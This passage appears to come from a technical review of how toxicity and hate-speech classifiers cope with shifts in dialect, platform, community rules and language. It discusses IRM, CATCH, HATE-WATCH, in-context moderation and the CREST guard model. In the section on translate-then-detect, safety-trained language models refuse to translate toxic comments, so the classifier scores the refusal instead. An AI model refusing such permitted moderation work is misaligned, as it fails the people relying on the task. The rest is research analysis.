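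Defining groups by their label creates a more basic problem for IRM. The best final classifier for a group of toxic comments calls everything toxic, while the best one for a group of non-toxic comments calls nothing toxic. A single classifier can be best for both groups only if the representation never gives a toxic comment and a non-toxic one the same value, so no imperfect classifier can satisfy IRM's constraint. CORAL has a similar problem because it pushes the features of toxic and non-toxic comments closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart. This may be why tuning favoured the smallest penalties.

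A developer could instead define one environment as all comments that mention Black people and another as all other comments. Each environment would contain both labels, but IRM would not require the classifier to discard the mention, because a representation that identifies the environment can satisfy IRM's condition.

Adragna and colleagues avoided both problems by including toxic and non-toxic comments, with and without the mention, in every environment and varying only the strength of the link. They suggest that subforums of a large site such as Reddit could provide natural environments of this kind, since users' topics and opinions differ widely between them.

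### Invariant rationalisation

Instead of penalising a classifier's gradients, invariant rationalisation hides words from it. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, applied the method to 86,000 tweets. It trains three networks together:

1. A generator selects some of the words in a tweet and masks the rest. The selected words are the rationale.
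2. One predictor estimates toxicity from the rationale alone.
3. A second predictor gets the rationale and the tweet's environment.

If the second predictor does better, the meaning of the selected words must vary between environments. The generator is therefore trained to keep the first predictor's loss low and to close the gap between the two predictors. A further penalty keeps the rationale short and favours adjacent words. The deployed classifier uses only the generator and the first predictor, so it doesn't need the environment as an input.

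The researchers trained two versions based on RoBERTa. The lexical version grouped tweets by whether they contained a neutral name for a minority, a slur against a minority, another offensive word, or none of these. The dialect version grouped them by estimated dialect. The table gives the false-positive rate on tweets with each property. The last row gives the F1 score over all tweets, which combines precision and recall.

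| | Ordinary training | Listed words deleted | Lexical environments | Dialect environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral name for a minority | 8.4% | 18.3% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Slur against a minority | 81.0% | 78.6% | 76.2% | 71.4% |
| Other offensive word | 63.4% | 61.7% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| AAE | 16.9% | 18.7% | 19.6% | 14.0% |
| F1, all tweets | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |

The false-positive rate for neutral names fell by more than half, with little loss in overall F1. Simply deleting the listed words more than doubled that rate. Chuang and colleagues suggest that no list can cover every word associated with a group, so the words it misses still carry the bias.

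However, among tweets with a neutral name, F1 fell from 90.1 to about 86 even though there were fewer false positives, so the classifier must have missed more toxic tweets. Chuang and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of tweets and to doubtful labels. In one of their examples, the generator masked the offensive words in a tweet threatening a former partner, and the classifier then labeled it harmless.

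It isn't clear that invariance caused the improvement. The dialect version did as well on neutral names as the lexical one, although its environments had nothing to do with names. In the lexical version, the penalty may even favour keeping a name. If the name is visible, both predictors can infer the environment from it, and the gap between them disappears. If it is hidden, the predictor that is given the environment has an advantage whenever the environments have different base rates. The gain could instead come from shorter rationales or from how the researchers chose among saved versions of each model. From those with an F1 close to the best, they picked the one with the lowest false-positive rate on development data.

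The results for slurs are also weak evidence, because the reported rates are all consistent with a test set that has only 14 harmless tweets in that category.

For dialect, the choice of environments seems to have mattered more. Dialect environments reduced the false-positive rate on AAE tweets by 3 points, while lexical ones increased it by about the same amount. A simpler method did at least as well. Chuang and colleagues reproduce earlier results from *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, in which training a larger RoBERTa model on only the hardest third of the examples reduced the rate from 16.8% to 13.7% with no loss of F1.

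### When the target decides the label

The mention of a group is sometimes evidence of harm, although these experiments treat it as a shortcut to remove. Civil Comments defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, regardless of the target. Hate speech policies usually depend on who is attacked, because they cover protected groups but not others, such as football teams.

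Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are hostile. Of these, 40 attack a protected group and count as hate speech, while 60 attack politicians or football teams and do not count. Another 200 comments mention a protected group without hostility. A classifier that flags every hostile comment has a precision of 40%, and one that flags every mention of a protected group has a precision of 17%. Flagging only hostile comments that mention a protected group catches all 40 with no false positives, assuming the group mentioned is always the target. If an invariance method removed all information about these mentions, the classifier's precision could be no higher than 40%.

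A better goal is to stop the classifier from treating the mention of an identity as evidence of toxicity by itself, while still letting it use the mention in combination with other words. Finer labels could help. Koh and colleagues note that Civil Comments also records whether a comment attacks someone's identity, and suggest that training on this label could teach a classifier to recognize comments that are toxic because of how they refer to an identity.

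Reclaimed slurs are harder because the same word can be an attack or an expression of solidarity. HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, includes both uses. Sabadin and colleagues report that four models tested by HateCheck's creators were only about 18% to 40% accurate on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but almost perfect on harmless swearing. A classifier can resolve many of these cases from the surrounding words. For others, it needs the conversation or some information about the author, because the meaning depends on who is speaking to whom.

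### Dialect bias in current moderation models

Recent tests find that dialect still affects moderation, though not always in the same direction. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a public toxicity classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others. This is weak evidence of bias, because Ghimire estimated false-positive rates by assuming that every tweet was harmless. Some of the gap could come from what people wrote rather than their dialect.

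In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) compared how several safety filters treated versions of the same text. They used a language model to rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five dialects of English. One open-source filter, NSFW-T, flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% of the same prompts in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell by 7.5 percentage points for Jamaican English.

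Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the increase. When Kim and colleagues added enough random typos to change a prompt's embedding as much as the dialect did, the false-positive rate changed by less than half a point. OpenAI's Moderation API, by contrast, flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught slightly fewer harmful ones in most dialects, which an audit that counted only false positives would have missed.

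These were machine translations that no native speakers had checked, so they may exaggerate some features of a dialect and omit others. The filters screen requests for images, so the results may not carry over to comments.

Evidence on larger language models is less direct. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) tested three as judges of toxicity and concluded that their judgements were consistent across dialects. Yet the models' answers cited dialect as an influence in 23% of cases for standard English and 62% for one American dialect, which suggests that they were sensitive to it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the character of people who wrote in AAE more negatively, and naming the dialect made this worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents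 in major pretraining datasets. Guard models built on language models could inherit these biases. Sabadin and colleagues tested two current guard models, but they compared languages, not dialects.

Kim and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by retraining a DistilBERT filter. With no dialect prompts in the training data, its worst-group accuracy was 68.2%. When dialects made up 0.5% of the data, ERM reached 84.6%, ERM with equal sampling of every dialect and label reached 90.8%, and Group DRO reached 91.5%. Equal sampling accounted for most of Group DRO's improvement over plain ERM, much as it did for IRM's on CivilComments-WILDS. But the results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 17 to 20 points.

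When dialects made up 1% or more of the data, even ERM had almost no dialect gap. A real moderation system would probably need a larger share of dialect data, because this test was easier in two ways. The harmful prompts came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, so the filter could partly succeed by recognising the source. The dialect prompts for training and testing also came from the same translation process, whereas real speakers of a dialect vary much more in how they write.

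## Changes of platform

When a developer moves a harm classifier to another platform, the users, the topics and the labelling rules can all change at once. Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection*, cite findings that hate on YouTube and Reddit tends to concern gender, while hate on Twitter and on Gab, a lightly moderated social network, tends to concern race. Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023), in *PEACE*, suggest that strict moderation pushes users towards sarcasm and other subtle forms of hate, while explicit language is more common on lenient platforms. Slang and typical comment length also differ, which matters for a classifier that relies on either.

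Researchers usually study a platform through a dataset rather than directly, and the dataset's properties depend heavily on how it was collected. In the Gab dataset used to test PEACE, 24% of posts are hateful, compared with 76% in the Gab dataset that the same group used a year later. A drop in performance between a Reddit dataset and a Gab dataset may therefore be due as much to sampling as to differences between the platforms.

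The labels vary just as much between datasets. Of the four benchmarks *PersonaHate* (2026) lists, some separate hate from merely offensive language and one grades posts by severity. Researchers who combine such datasets usually reduce the labels to two. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) does this with sixteen datasets, counting "offensive" posts as hate in three of them, and warns that this affects comparisons between datasets. *xList-Hate* (2026) attributes the disagreement to definitions of hate speech that vary between legal, cultural and institutional settings.

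### How far detectors drop, and why

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, cite an earlier test on four English datasets in which macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) fell by 2 to 30 percentage points when the training and test data came from different datasets. They found a larger drop, from 0.795 to 0.431, when they trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, an English dataset of offensive language, and tested it on the English part of another dataset, MLMA.

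Ren and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to different annotation standards. OLID's labels emphasise direct insults and profanity, while MLMA's also cover a lot of indirect discrimination. But the base rate also changed. About a third of OLID's texts are offensive, compared with 88% of MLMA's English texts, because MLMA's creators searched for words that name identity groups.

The reported results allow a rough estimate of the base rate's effect. On OLID's test set, the detector caught 67.9% of offensive texts, and its macro-F1 implies a false-positive rate of about 10%. If both rates had stayed the same on MLMA, the new base rate alone would have reduced macro-F1 to about 0.61, which is half of the drop. The other half comes from differences in definitions, topics and vocabulary, whose effects this test can't separate. Isolating the effect of the definitions would require annotators to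 label the same texts under both sets of rules.

Fine-tuning the detector on 500 of MLMA's English texts, to adapt it to the new labels, lowered its score on OLID to an average of 0.44, with a range of 0.25 to 0.69 over three runs. It scored 0.51 on MLMA's English texts, barely above the 0.47 that a classifier would get by calling everything offensive. Training on a larger pool of MLMA texts in three languages, with some OLID texts mixed in, avoided most of the drop on OLID. That detector scored 0.75 on OLID and 0.54 on MLMA's English texts.

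Transfer isn't always this poor. The best detectors trained on *PersonaHate*'s synthetic posts reached an F1 above 70% on three of its four benchmarks. It is hard to say what makes one transfer harder than another because most cross-dataset tests include no clear measure of how much the two datasets differ (*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, 2025).

### PEACE: sentiment and aggression as stable cues

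Between 2023 and 2024, one research group published three methods for training a hate-speech detector on one platform and using it on others. The first, PEACE, rests on the assumption that negative sentiment and aggression accompany hate everywhere. It classifies a post in four steps:

1. Two networks read the post. One has already learned to recognise sentiment and the other aggression, and neither changes during training.
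2. The program records how much attention each network pays to each word.
3. A small network combines the two sets of attention values into one weight per word.
4. A third network, based on RoBERTa, also reads the post. The program multiplies its output by the weights, and a final layer predicts whether the post is hateful.

The network is trained only with the ordinary classification loss, adjusted for unequal class sizes. In the published equations, the final layer receives only the network's summary of the whole post, multiplied by a single weight. The cues can therefore affect the prediction only through that weight, unless the code differs from the equations.

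Sheth and colleagues tested PEACE on five English datasets, from Gab, Reddit, Wikipedia, Facebook and a mixture of Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. Removing both the sentiment and aggression cues, which leaves an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, gave the worst results of any version on other platforms. The sentiment and aggression networks had learned from many labelled social media posts, which gave PEACE information that the ordinary classifier lacked. So the cues seem to help, but perhaps because of this extra information rather than because they are stable.

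The cues may also not be stable. People describing abuse they have suffered may sound negative and angry, while a politely worded stereotype may show neither sentiment nor aggression. On the Facebook data, PEACE made more errors on comments labelled offensive, which were often indirect, than on comments that called for violence.

### CATCH and HATE-WATCH: separating out the target

The second method, CATCH, treats the target of a post as the part that depends on the platform. Each training post needs a hate label and a target label, such as race, religion or gender. RoBERTa turns the post into a list of numbers. One branch of the network computes a "causal" part from this list, and another computes a target part. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the post from both parts, but the hate classifier uses only the causal part.

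The training loss combines the errors in predicting hate, reconstructing the post and predicting the target with penalties that keep each part close to a simple standard distribution. With the reported settings, the target error has a weight of 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.001, or one forty-thousandth of the weight on the hate error. Sheth and colleagues nevertheless report that performance falls when they remove the target error from the loss.

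The third method, HATE-WATCH, does not need target labels, which many datasets lack. *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement* (Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) has the network predict each post's target category and uses only the high-confidence predictions. A contrastive loss pulls posts with the same predicted category together and pushes posts with different ones apart. Another term discourages overconfident predictions. The rest of the design resembles CATCH.

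The table gives average macro-F1, calculated from the reported results. HateBERT is BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. HateXplain is a BERT model trained on Twitter and Gab posts in which annotators marked the words that justified their labels.

| Tests | Detector | Training platform | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEACE, five datasets | HateBERT | 0.88 | 0.64 |
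| | HateXplain | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| | PEACE | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| CATCH, four datasets | HateBERT | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| | PEACE | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| | CATCH | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| HATE-WATCH, four datasets | HateBERT | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| | PEACE | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| | HATE-WATCH | 0.84 | 0.60 |

On platforms other than the training platform, each new method scored 2 to 5 points higher than the next best detector in the table. CATCH scored about 5 points higher than HateBERT on other platforms but 8 points lower on the training platform. All the detectors still performed much worse on other platforms than on the training platform.

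The small gains are also uncertain. The tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs, and the YouTube dataset has only 1,026 comments. HateBERT, trained on YouTube and tested on Gab, scored 0.62 in the CATCH paper, higher than CATCH itself, but 0.52 in the HATE-WATCH paper. That difference for a single baseline is larger than most of the gains.

On the two platforms that had target labels, HATE-WATCH scored 0.65 from Gab to YouTube and 0.53 from YouTube to Gab, close to CATCH's 0.66 and 0.56. A version that used target labels from GPT-4 scored only 0.60 and 0.51, even though at least 80% of those labels were right. If the benefit came from isolating the target, mostly correct labels should work better than the network's own guesses.

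Unlike IRM, all three methods train on a single platform, so their training data cannot show which features are stable across platforms. Their designers instead assume which features are stable.

### Do overlapping representations show invariance?

To check whether CATCH had learned invariant features, Sheth and colleagues trained it on Gab and plotted its causal representations of posts from all four platforms. They used t-SNE, which arranges items in two dimensions so that similar ones tend to be close together. The points from different platforms overlapped more for CATCH than for HateBERT, HateXplain or PEACE, and the researchers took this as evidence of invariance. They drew a similar conclusion from plots for HATE-WATCH.

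At best, such a plot is evidence of feature alignment, which doesn't guarantee an invariant predictor. t-SNE can also hide differences, because it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two.

Complete overlap would be a bad sign for these datasets. Hateful posts make up 76% of the Gab data and 28% of the Reddit data. If the representations had the same distribution on both, the error rates of any classifier using them would add up to at least 47 percentage points across the two datasets, by the bound derived earlier.

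Two other tests would be more informative. To check for class-conditional alignment, the developer could train a second classifier to predict the platform from the representation, separately for hateful and harmless posts. The developer could also check for an invariant predictor by comparing what fraction of posts with similar scores are actually hateful on each platform.

### Does removing the target remove evidence of hate?

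CATCH's causal diagram has no arrow from the target to the hate label, which implies that whom a post attacks doesn't affect whether it is hateful. This conflicts with the many hate speech policies that cover only attacks on protected groups.

CATCH may not ignore the target, however. No term in its loss penalises the causal part for containing the target, and the hate loss rewards this whenever the target helps to predict the label. CATCH's low score on the training platform could come from discarding useful information or from its many other differences from HateBERT. Sheth and colleagues did not test a hate classifier that uses both the causal and target parts. Comparing such a classifier with one that uses only the causal part would directly measure how much useful information is lost on each platform.

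A later method from the same university separates the parts more forcefully. Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, divide a post's representation into the writer's motivation, the target, the style and the context, which includes the platform. Additional networks are trained to predict the context from each of the first three parts, while those parts are trained to prevent this. Training also penalizes overlap between the parts. The hate classifier uses only the motivation. Zhao and colleagues report an average macro-F1 of 0.81 when moving between explicit and implicit hate, a relative improvement of 13% over the best earlier method. This result measures transfer between styles, and style is only part of what changes between platforms.

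### When communities have conflicting rules

In Zhao and colleagues' causal diagram, the context affects both the text and, directly, the hate label. This is realistic, because platforms differ in how strict their moderators are, but it undermines the case for a classifier that uses motivation alone. If the same motivation leads to a hate label on one platform and not on another, the relation between motivation and label isn't invariant, however well the network isolates the motivation.

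Reddit illustrates the problem because volunteer moderators add their own rules for each forum to the site's rules. For example, a support forum might let members quote insults they have received but ban jokes about violence, while a comedy forum allows the jokes but bans the insults, even in quotation. Any decision a classifier makes about one of these posts from the text alone is wrong on one of the forums. If quoted insults and violent jokes each make up 5% of posts on both forums, the classifier's error rates on the two forums must add up to at least 10 percentage points, and more training data cannot lower that minimum.

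Separate thresholds don't help here, because the support forum needs the jokes to score higher than the quotations and the comedy forum needs the reverse. A shared measure of severity is useful only when communities agree on the order, and separate thresholds can then help if one forum is stricter than the other. If both ban threats and only one bans swearing, a classifier that scores threats above swearing and swearing above everything else can serve both, with a lower threshold on the stricter forum.

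An invariance method wouldn't help either, because it is designed to discard the features that identify the jokes and quotations, and each forum needs those features to enforce its rules.

### Putting the rules in the prompt

The alternative is to give the classifier the local rules as an input. This is fairly easy with in-context learning, in which a large language model's prompt contains a task description, some labelled examples, and then the text to classify. The model's weights don't change, so each community or user can have a different prompt.

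Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) tested this in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* with Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, on posts from Mastodon, a network of independently run social media servers. They counted toxic language, spam and negative sentiment as harmful. The table compares three kinds of prompt, each with 48 examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
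|---|---|---|---|---|
| From public datasets | 72.4% | 88.3% | 20.3% | 0.795 |
| From Mastodon | 71.4% | 83.6% | 22.4% | 0.770 |
| From Mastodon, with reasons | 96.6% | 80.0% | 1.9% | 0.875 |

Local examples alone made the results slightly worse. The improvement came when each example included a sentence, written by another language model, that explained its label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raw labels on ambiguous posts are too noisy for the model to infer the rule. They didn't report a test of public examples with explanations, which might have worked just as well.

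The test set also makes these figures hard to apply to ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues used the same model to sort 15,000 posts, of which it flagged 2,384, and then drew half of the 3,000 test posts from the flagged ones. If the model flagged nearly the same posts in the test with public examples as in this first pass, reweighting the results gives a recall of about 60% and a false-positive rate of about 5% on ordinary posts. Of the test posts counted as harmful, 63% were merely negative, such as complaints, which few communities would ban.

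In a separate test on public datasets, the researchers changed the rules for what counts as harmful. To simulate a user who doesn't mind toxic language, they added toxic texts labelled as harmless to the prompt. One or two of these worked when the prompt contained few other examples, but they had less effect as more ordinary examples were added. With eight of them and a written definition saying that toxic text was acceptable, the model allowed about 99% of toxic texts even when the prompt had 128 other examples. Its performance on spam and negative sentiment didn't decline.

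This shows that a prompt can reverse a label, which an invariant classifier that sees only the text cannot do. But the rule covered one broad category, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the rules of any real Mastodon community. Blocking toxic text as a "new" category was also an easy test, because the model usually classified it as harmful even without toxic examples in the prompt.

### When the source predicts the label

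Pooling data from several platforms creates another problem, even if the platforms have identical rules. Suppose 80% of the texts from one source are hateful, but only 20% of those from another are. A classifier can then lower its training loss by recognising the source from its formatting or vocabulary and using it to predict the label. If the first source later supplies mostly harmless texts, the classifier will flag too many of them. Tan and colleagues use the term provenance shift for such a change in *P*(*Y* | *Z*), where *Z* is the source, between training and deployment.

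Their toolkit measures how much damage this does. It resamples the data to give the link between source and label a chosen strength, while keeping the overall base rate and the size of each source constant. In the main test, the two sources had the 80% and 20% rates above during training and the reverse during testing. The hate-speech data combined two existing datasets and contained about 52,000 texts. Tan and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for each method and repeated the best one five times.

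| Training method | Worst-group accuracy with the rates swapped |
|---|---|
| ERM | 51% |
| IRM | 51% |
| DANN | 52% |
| CORAL | 49% |
| DANN matched within each class | 45% |
| Group DRO | 50% |
| Upsampling | 58% |
| Downsampling | 61% |

IRM did no better than ERM. The within-class version of DANN did worst, although it is designed to meet the condition that Tan and colleagues' theory recommends. Tan and colleagues observed that texts from different sources remained apart in the networks' representations, and that feature-matching methods couldn't easily close these gaps.

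Downsampling discards texts until both labels are equally common in each source. With rates of 80% and 20%, this removes 60% of the training data, yet it gave the best result. Once the source no longer predicts the label, using it does little to reduce error in ordinary training. Upsampling, which repeats the rarer kinds of text instead, did nearly as well. Both methods need hateful and harmless texts from every source, so neither can balance a collection in which some sources have only one label.

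Developers can also use the toolkit before deployment to anticipate a drop in accuracy. On each of three datasets with multiple sources, the worst-group accuracy of ERM changed almost linearly with the strength of the link between source and label in the test data. Accuracy on data like the training set predicted worst-group accuracy poorly. A developer could measure this linear relation in advance and then estimate the drop as the mix of incoming texts changes, if some of those texts have labels. The estimate applies only to sources already in the training data, because the toolkit does not test transfer to a new platform.

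## Changes of language

When an English-language forum opens to Italian speakers, almost none of the words in their comments appear in the training data of the forum's harm classifier. Labelled examples of harm are scarce in most languages other than English, so developers often train a classifier in one or a few languages and use it in many more.

### How one classifier can score many languages

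A multilingual encoder is a language model that converts text in many languages into lists of numbers in the same format. XLM-R, a widely used encoder, was trained to predict hidden words in 2.5 terabytes of web text in 100 languages. It splits text in every language into pieces from a shared vocabulary and processes them with the same weights. Names, numbers and borrowed words occur in many languages, and words with similar meanings tend to appear near similar words, so a sentence and its translation often end up with similar numbers.

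To build a harm classifier, a developer adds a final layer to the encoder and trains the network on labelled English comments. The final layer receives only the encoder's numerical output, so it can score an Italian comment without any Italian training labels. Researchers call this zero-shot cross-lingual transfer.

Invariance to language means that a text and its translation should receive the same score. This is a form of counterfactual invariance, with language as the attribute that shouldn't matter, and it discards no predictive information if a translation should always get the same label as the original. Equal scores don't guarantee an invariant predictor, though. If the ambiguous remark about new neighbours is harmful more often on Italian forums than on English ones, a classifier can score both versions alike and still be badly calibrated in one language.

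### Ways to make translations score alike

The simplest way to train a harm classifier across languages is to translate the labelled English examples and keep their labels. The classifier then sees the same content with the same label in every language. But the translations contain only what English speakers wrote, so the classifier learns nothing about insults that exist only in Italian. If the translation softens a threat, the classifier also learns to label the softened version as harmful.

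A developer can instead translate each incoming text into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compares this approach with publicly available classifiers that read the original text. When those classifiers had no training data from the same source, the best combination of translator and English classifier had a higher AUROC in 13 of 16 languages. When they did have such data, translation had the higher AUROC in only three of seven languages. The researchers chose the best combinations using the test results, which favours whichever approach has more combinations. Translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when they held the classifier fixed.

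Translation helped more in languages with plenty of web text and good translation systems, so it helps least where labelled data are hardest to find. Language models trained to be safe sometimes refused to translate toxic comments, so the classifier scored the refusal instead of the comment. Training the models further on translation reduced the refusal rate in every language.

Alignment penalises the distance between the representations of a sentence and its translation during training. An older version aligns single words. *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022) uses word representations shared between English and German to train a German classifier from English labels. Alignment can erase information that a text carries but its translation lacks, such as how vulgar a word is or whether people use it only among friends.

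Adversarial training, as in DANN, removes the language's identity from the representation and needs no paired sentences. Because it aligns features across languages, it guarantees errors when the share of hateful texts differs between them. In the test sets used by *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), 30% of the Urdu texts and 62.5% of the Spanish ones are hateful. With perfectly aligned features, any classifier's error rates on those two sets would add up to at least 32.5 percentage points. Removing the language can also remove the meaning of a word. *Negro* is the ordinary Spanish word for the colour black, and a classifier that can't tell Spanish from English may treat it as an offensive term for a person.

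### When a translation deserves a different label

In *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Nozza (2021) found a clear case in which a classifier should not give a text and its translation the same score. She fine-tuned multilingual BERT on English, Italian and Spanish tweets, with separate datasets for hate against immigrants and against women. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

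| Test data | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Trained on the third language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, Italian | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Immigrants, Spanish | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Women, Italian | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Women, Spanish | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Transfer worked fairly well for hate speech against immigrants but badly for hate speech against women, mainly because of swearing. The Italian exclamation *porca puttana* literally insults a woman, but Italians use it much as English speakers use "damn it". A classifier trained on English and Spanish treated it as a literal insult. It correctly classified about 3% of the Italian tweets containing this or a similar exclamation, while a classifier trained on Italian correctly classified about 99%. If the transferred classifier had matched the Italian one on those tweets, its accuracy on the whole Italian test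 set would have been 28 percentage points higher.

These expressions appeared in 29% of the Italian test tweets and 78% of the Spanish ones, partly because the datasets' creators had searched for such words. Ordinary traffic would contain fewer, so the overall scores probably overstate the damage. But the classifier would still wrongly flag people who were merely swearing.

Adding 25 labeled Italian tweets, 1% of the Italian training data, to the English and Spanish data corrected much of the problem, raising macro-F1 on the Italian tweets about women from 0.44 to 0.66. Such a small sample can help this much because a single misread cue caused so many of the errors.

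Training in another language can also remove a shortcut. The classifier trained on English tweets about immigrants scored 0.37 on English test tweets because it relied too heavily on hashtags that the dataset's creators had used as search terms. Classifiers trained on Italian or Spanish had not learned those hashtags and scored about 0.6 on the same test.

With swearing such as *porca puttana*, the fault lies in the translation rather than in translation invariance, because equal scores would be correct if the encoder matched it with "damn it". But some expressions have no equivalent to match. In one Chinese example from Bokaei and colleagues, the writer blames the Yang family for ruining a Tang emperor's reputation, a historical reference that people use to disparage women. Translated literally into English, it is only a remark about Chinese history. If the original is hateful and the translation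 isn't, a classifier that scores them alike must be wrong about one of them. Slurs raise the same difficulty when the other language has only a neutral name for the group.

### What newer models show

Larger encoders reduced the gap without closing it. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (Montariol, Riabi and Seddah, 2022) repeated Nozza's comparison with the same amount of training data, 1,618 tweets, for each language and target. It also mixed and re-split each dataset, which removed the problem with the English hashtags. The table gives average macro-F1, calculated from the paper's results. XLM-T is XLM-R trained further on 200 million tweets in more than 30 languages.

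| Encoder | Immigrants, same language | Immigrants, other language | Women, same language | Women, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 77 | 58 | 80 | 47 |
| XLM-R | 79 | 62 | 81 | 55 |
| XLM-T | 80 | 63 | 83 | 61 |

Training on unlabelled tweets helped most where swearing had caused errors, perhaps because the tweets gave XLM-T examples of how people use swear words. But XLM-T's score still fell by 22 points on average when the training and test languages differed. Montariol and colleagues also ran XLM-R on HateCheck's test cases in the three languages. Transfer between languages lowered scores most on cases with slurs, by 15 points for classifiers trained on data about immigrants and 17 for those trained on data about women.

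When the researchers also trained XLM-R to recognise sentiment and names in all three languages, transfer improved by 2.5 points for immigrants but worsened by 4.7 points for women. Sentiment may be a poor guide to misogyny in a dataset full of harmless swearing.

Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model, Llama 3 8B, separately on hate-speech datasets in 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. The Urdu version scored 85 on Hindi and 79 on Bengali, the same as the versions trained on those languages. The English version did worse, scoring 78 on French (compared with 94 for the French version) and 69 on German (compared with 90 for the German version). Transfer failed completely between some distant languages. For example, the Chinese version scored 38 on Arabic, which is worse than random guessing.

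Structural similarity between the languages predicted transfer best of the three factors the researchers measured, but it left much unexplained, with a rank correlation of 0.46. For example, the Indonesian version scored 79 on Persian, almost as high as the Persian version's 80, although the two languages are unrelated. After reading examples, Bokaei and colleagues hypothesize that shared religious and political themes may help.

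The same reading of examples suggests that explicit slurs and death wishes transfer even between distant languages, but that sarcasm and local references often do not. The Persian version detected a French message that combined a death wish with a racial insult. The Urdu version missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali version detected, and the Spanish version missed the remark about the Tang emperor. The Korean version did much better on indirect Chinese examples like this one.

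In another experiment, Bokaei and colleagues tested whether one classifier could serve all 14 languages. They trained it on 2,000 texts from each language, and it scored 67 on Persian, compared with 80 when trained on Persian alone. The mixture contained nearly all of the 2,060 Persian training texts, so adding the other languages must have caused most of the drop. Scores also fell by 10 points for Bengali and 15 for Malay.

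Training on groups of languages that transferred well to each other worked better, with an average gain of 2.9 points over single-language training. Like partial invariance, this approach requires features to work only across similar environments. However, the researchers chose the groups using the same transfer results they were trying to improve, so some of the gain is unsurprising. Two smaller Gemma models showed the same general pattern.

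Each language in this study came with its own dataset and labelling rules, so the results can't separate the effect of changing the language from the effect of changing the rules. The 13-point drop on Persian may be partly because its annotators used a different standard.

More English training can make transfer worse. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a language model fully fine-tuned on English hate-speech data did worse at classifying hate in other languages than before the fine-tuning. It still classified harmless HateCheck examples almost perfectly in every language, so its errors on HateCheck were mainly missed hate. Nozza's classifiers, by contrast, had produced false alarms.

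### CREST: from 13 training languages to 100

The work above concerns hate speech. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, applied cross-lingual transfer to a guard model meant to cover 100 languages. They chose the training languages in four steps:

1. They translated MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, into 100 languages.
2. XLM-R converted each translated prompt into numbers, which they averaged to give one point per language.
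3. A clustering algorithm sorted the 100 points into eight groups.
4. They chose one or two languages with plentiful data from each group, 13 in all, including English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili.

They then translated about 30,000 labelled conversations between people and language models into the 13 languages and fine-tuned XLM-R on them. Averaged over six test sets, the larger version's F1 for harmful text was 86.3 in English. In 11 languages that have little data and were not in the training set, it ranged from 82.6 for Icelandic to 86.3 for Javanese.

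All 11 languages belong to groups that include a training language, so these scores measure transfer to fairly closely related languages. To measure transfer to more distant languages, Bansal and Mishra trained separate models on Hindi, Chinese or both, and tested them on six languages from each of two groups.

| Test languages | Trained on Hindi | Trained on Chinese | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
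| Hindi's group | 86.3 | 82.7 | 87.6 |
| Chinese's group | 85.1 | 85.8 | 87.4 |

Training within the group helped by 3.6 points in one case and 0.8 in the other, a small gain compared with the differences between hate-speech datasets. Labels in the target language also added little. On Assamese, a model trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. On Sindhi, the Hindi model scored slightly higher than the one trained on Sindhi.

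These results look much better than those for hate speech, but the test was easier because Bansal and Mishra machine-translated both the training data and the non-English versions of the six test sets from English. No prompt therefore depends on an insult or reference that English lacks, and a model can do well by recovering the English meaning. The scores are good evidence of translation invariance, but only weak evidence that the model recognises harm as local speakers express it.

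CREST scored lower on data written by local speakers. On IndicSafe, a collection of Indian safety examples, the larger version scored 84.9 on English translations and 81.8 on the originals. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which reflects regional norms, the larger version scored 56.8 and the smaller version 69.4. DuoGuard, a rival guard model that scored far below CREST on the English tests, scored 76.6. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result illustrates the limits of relying on translation.

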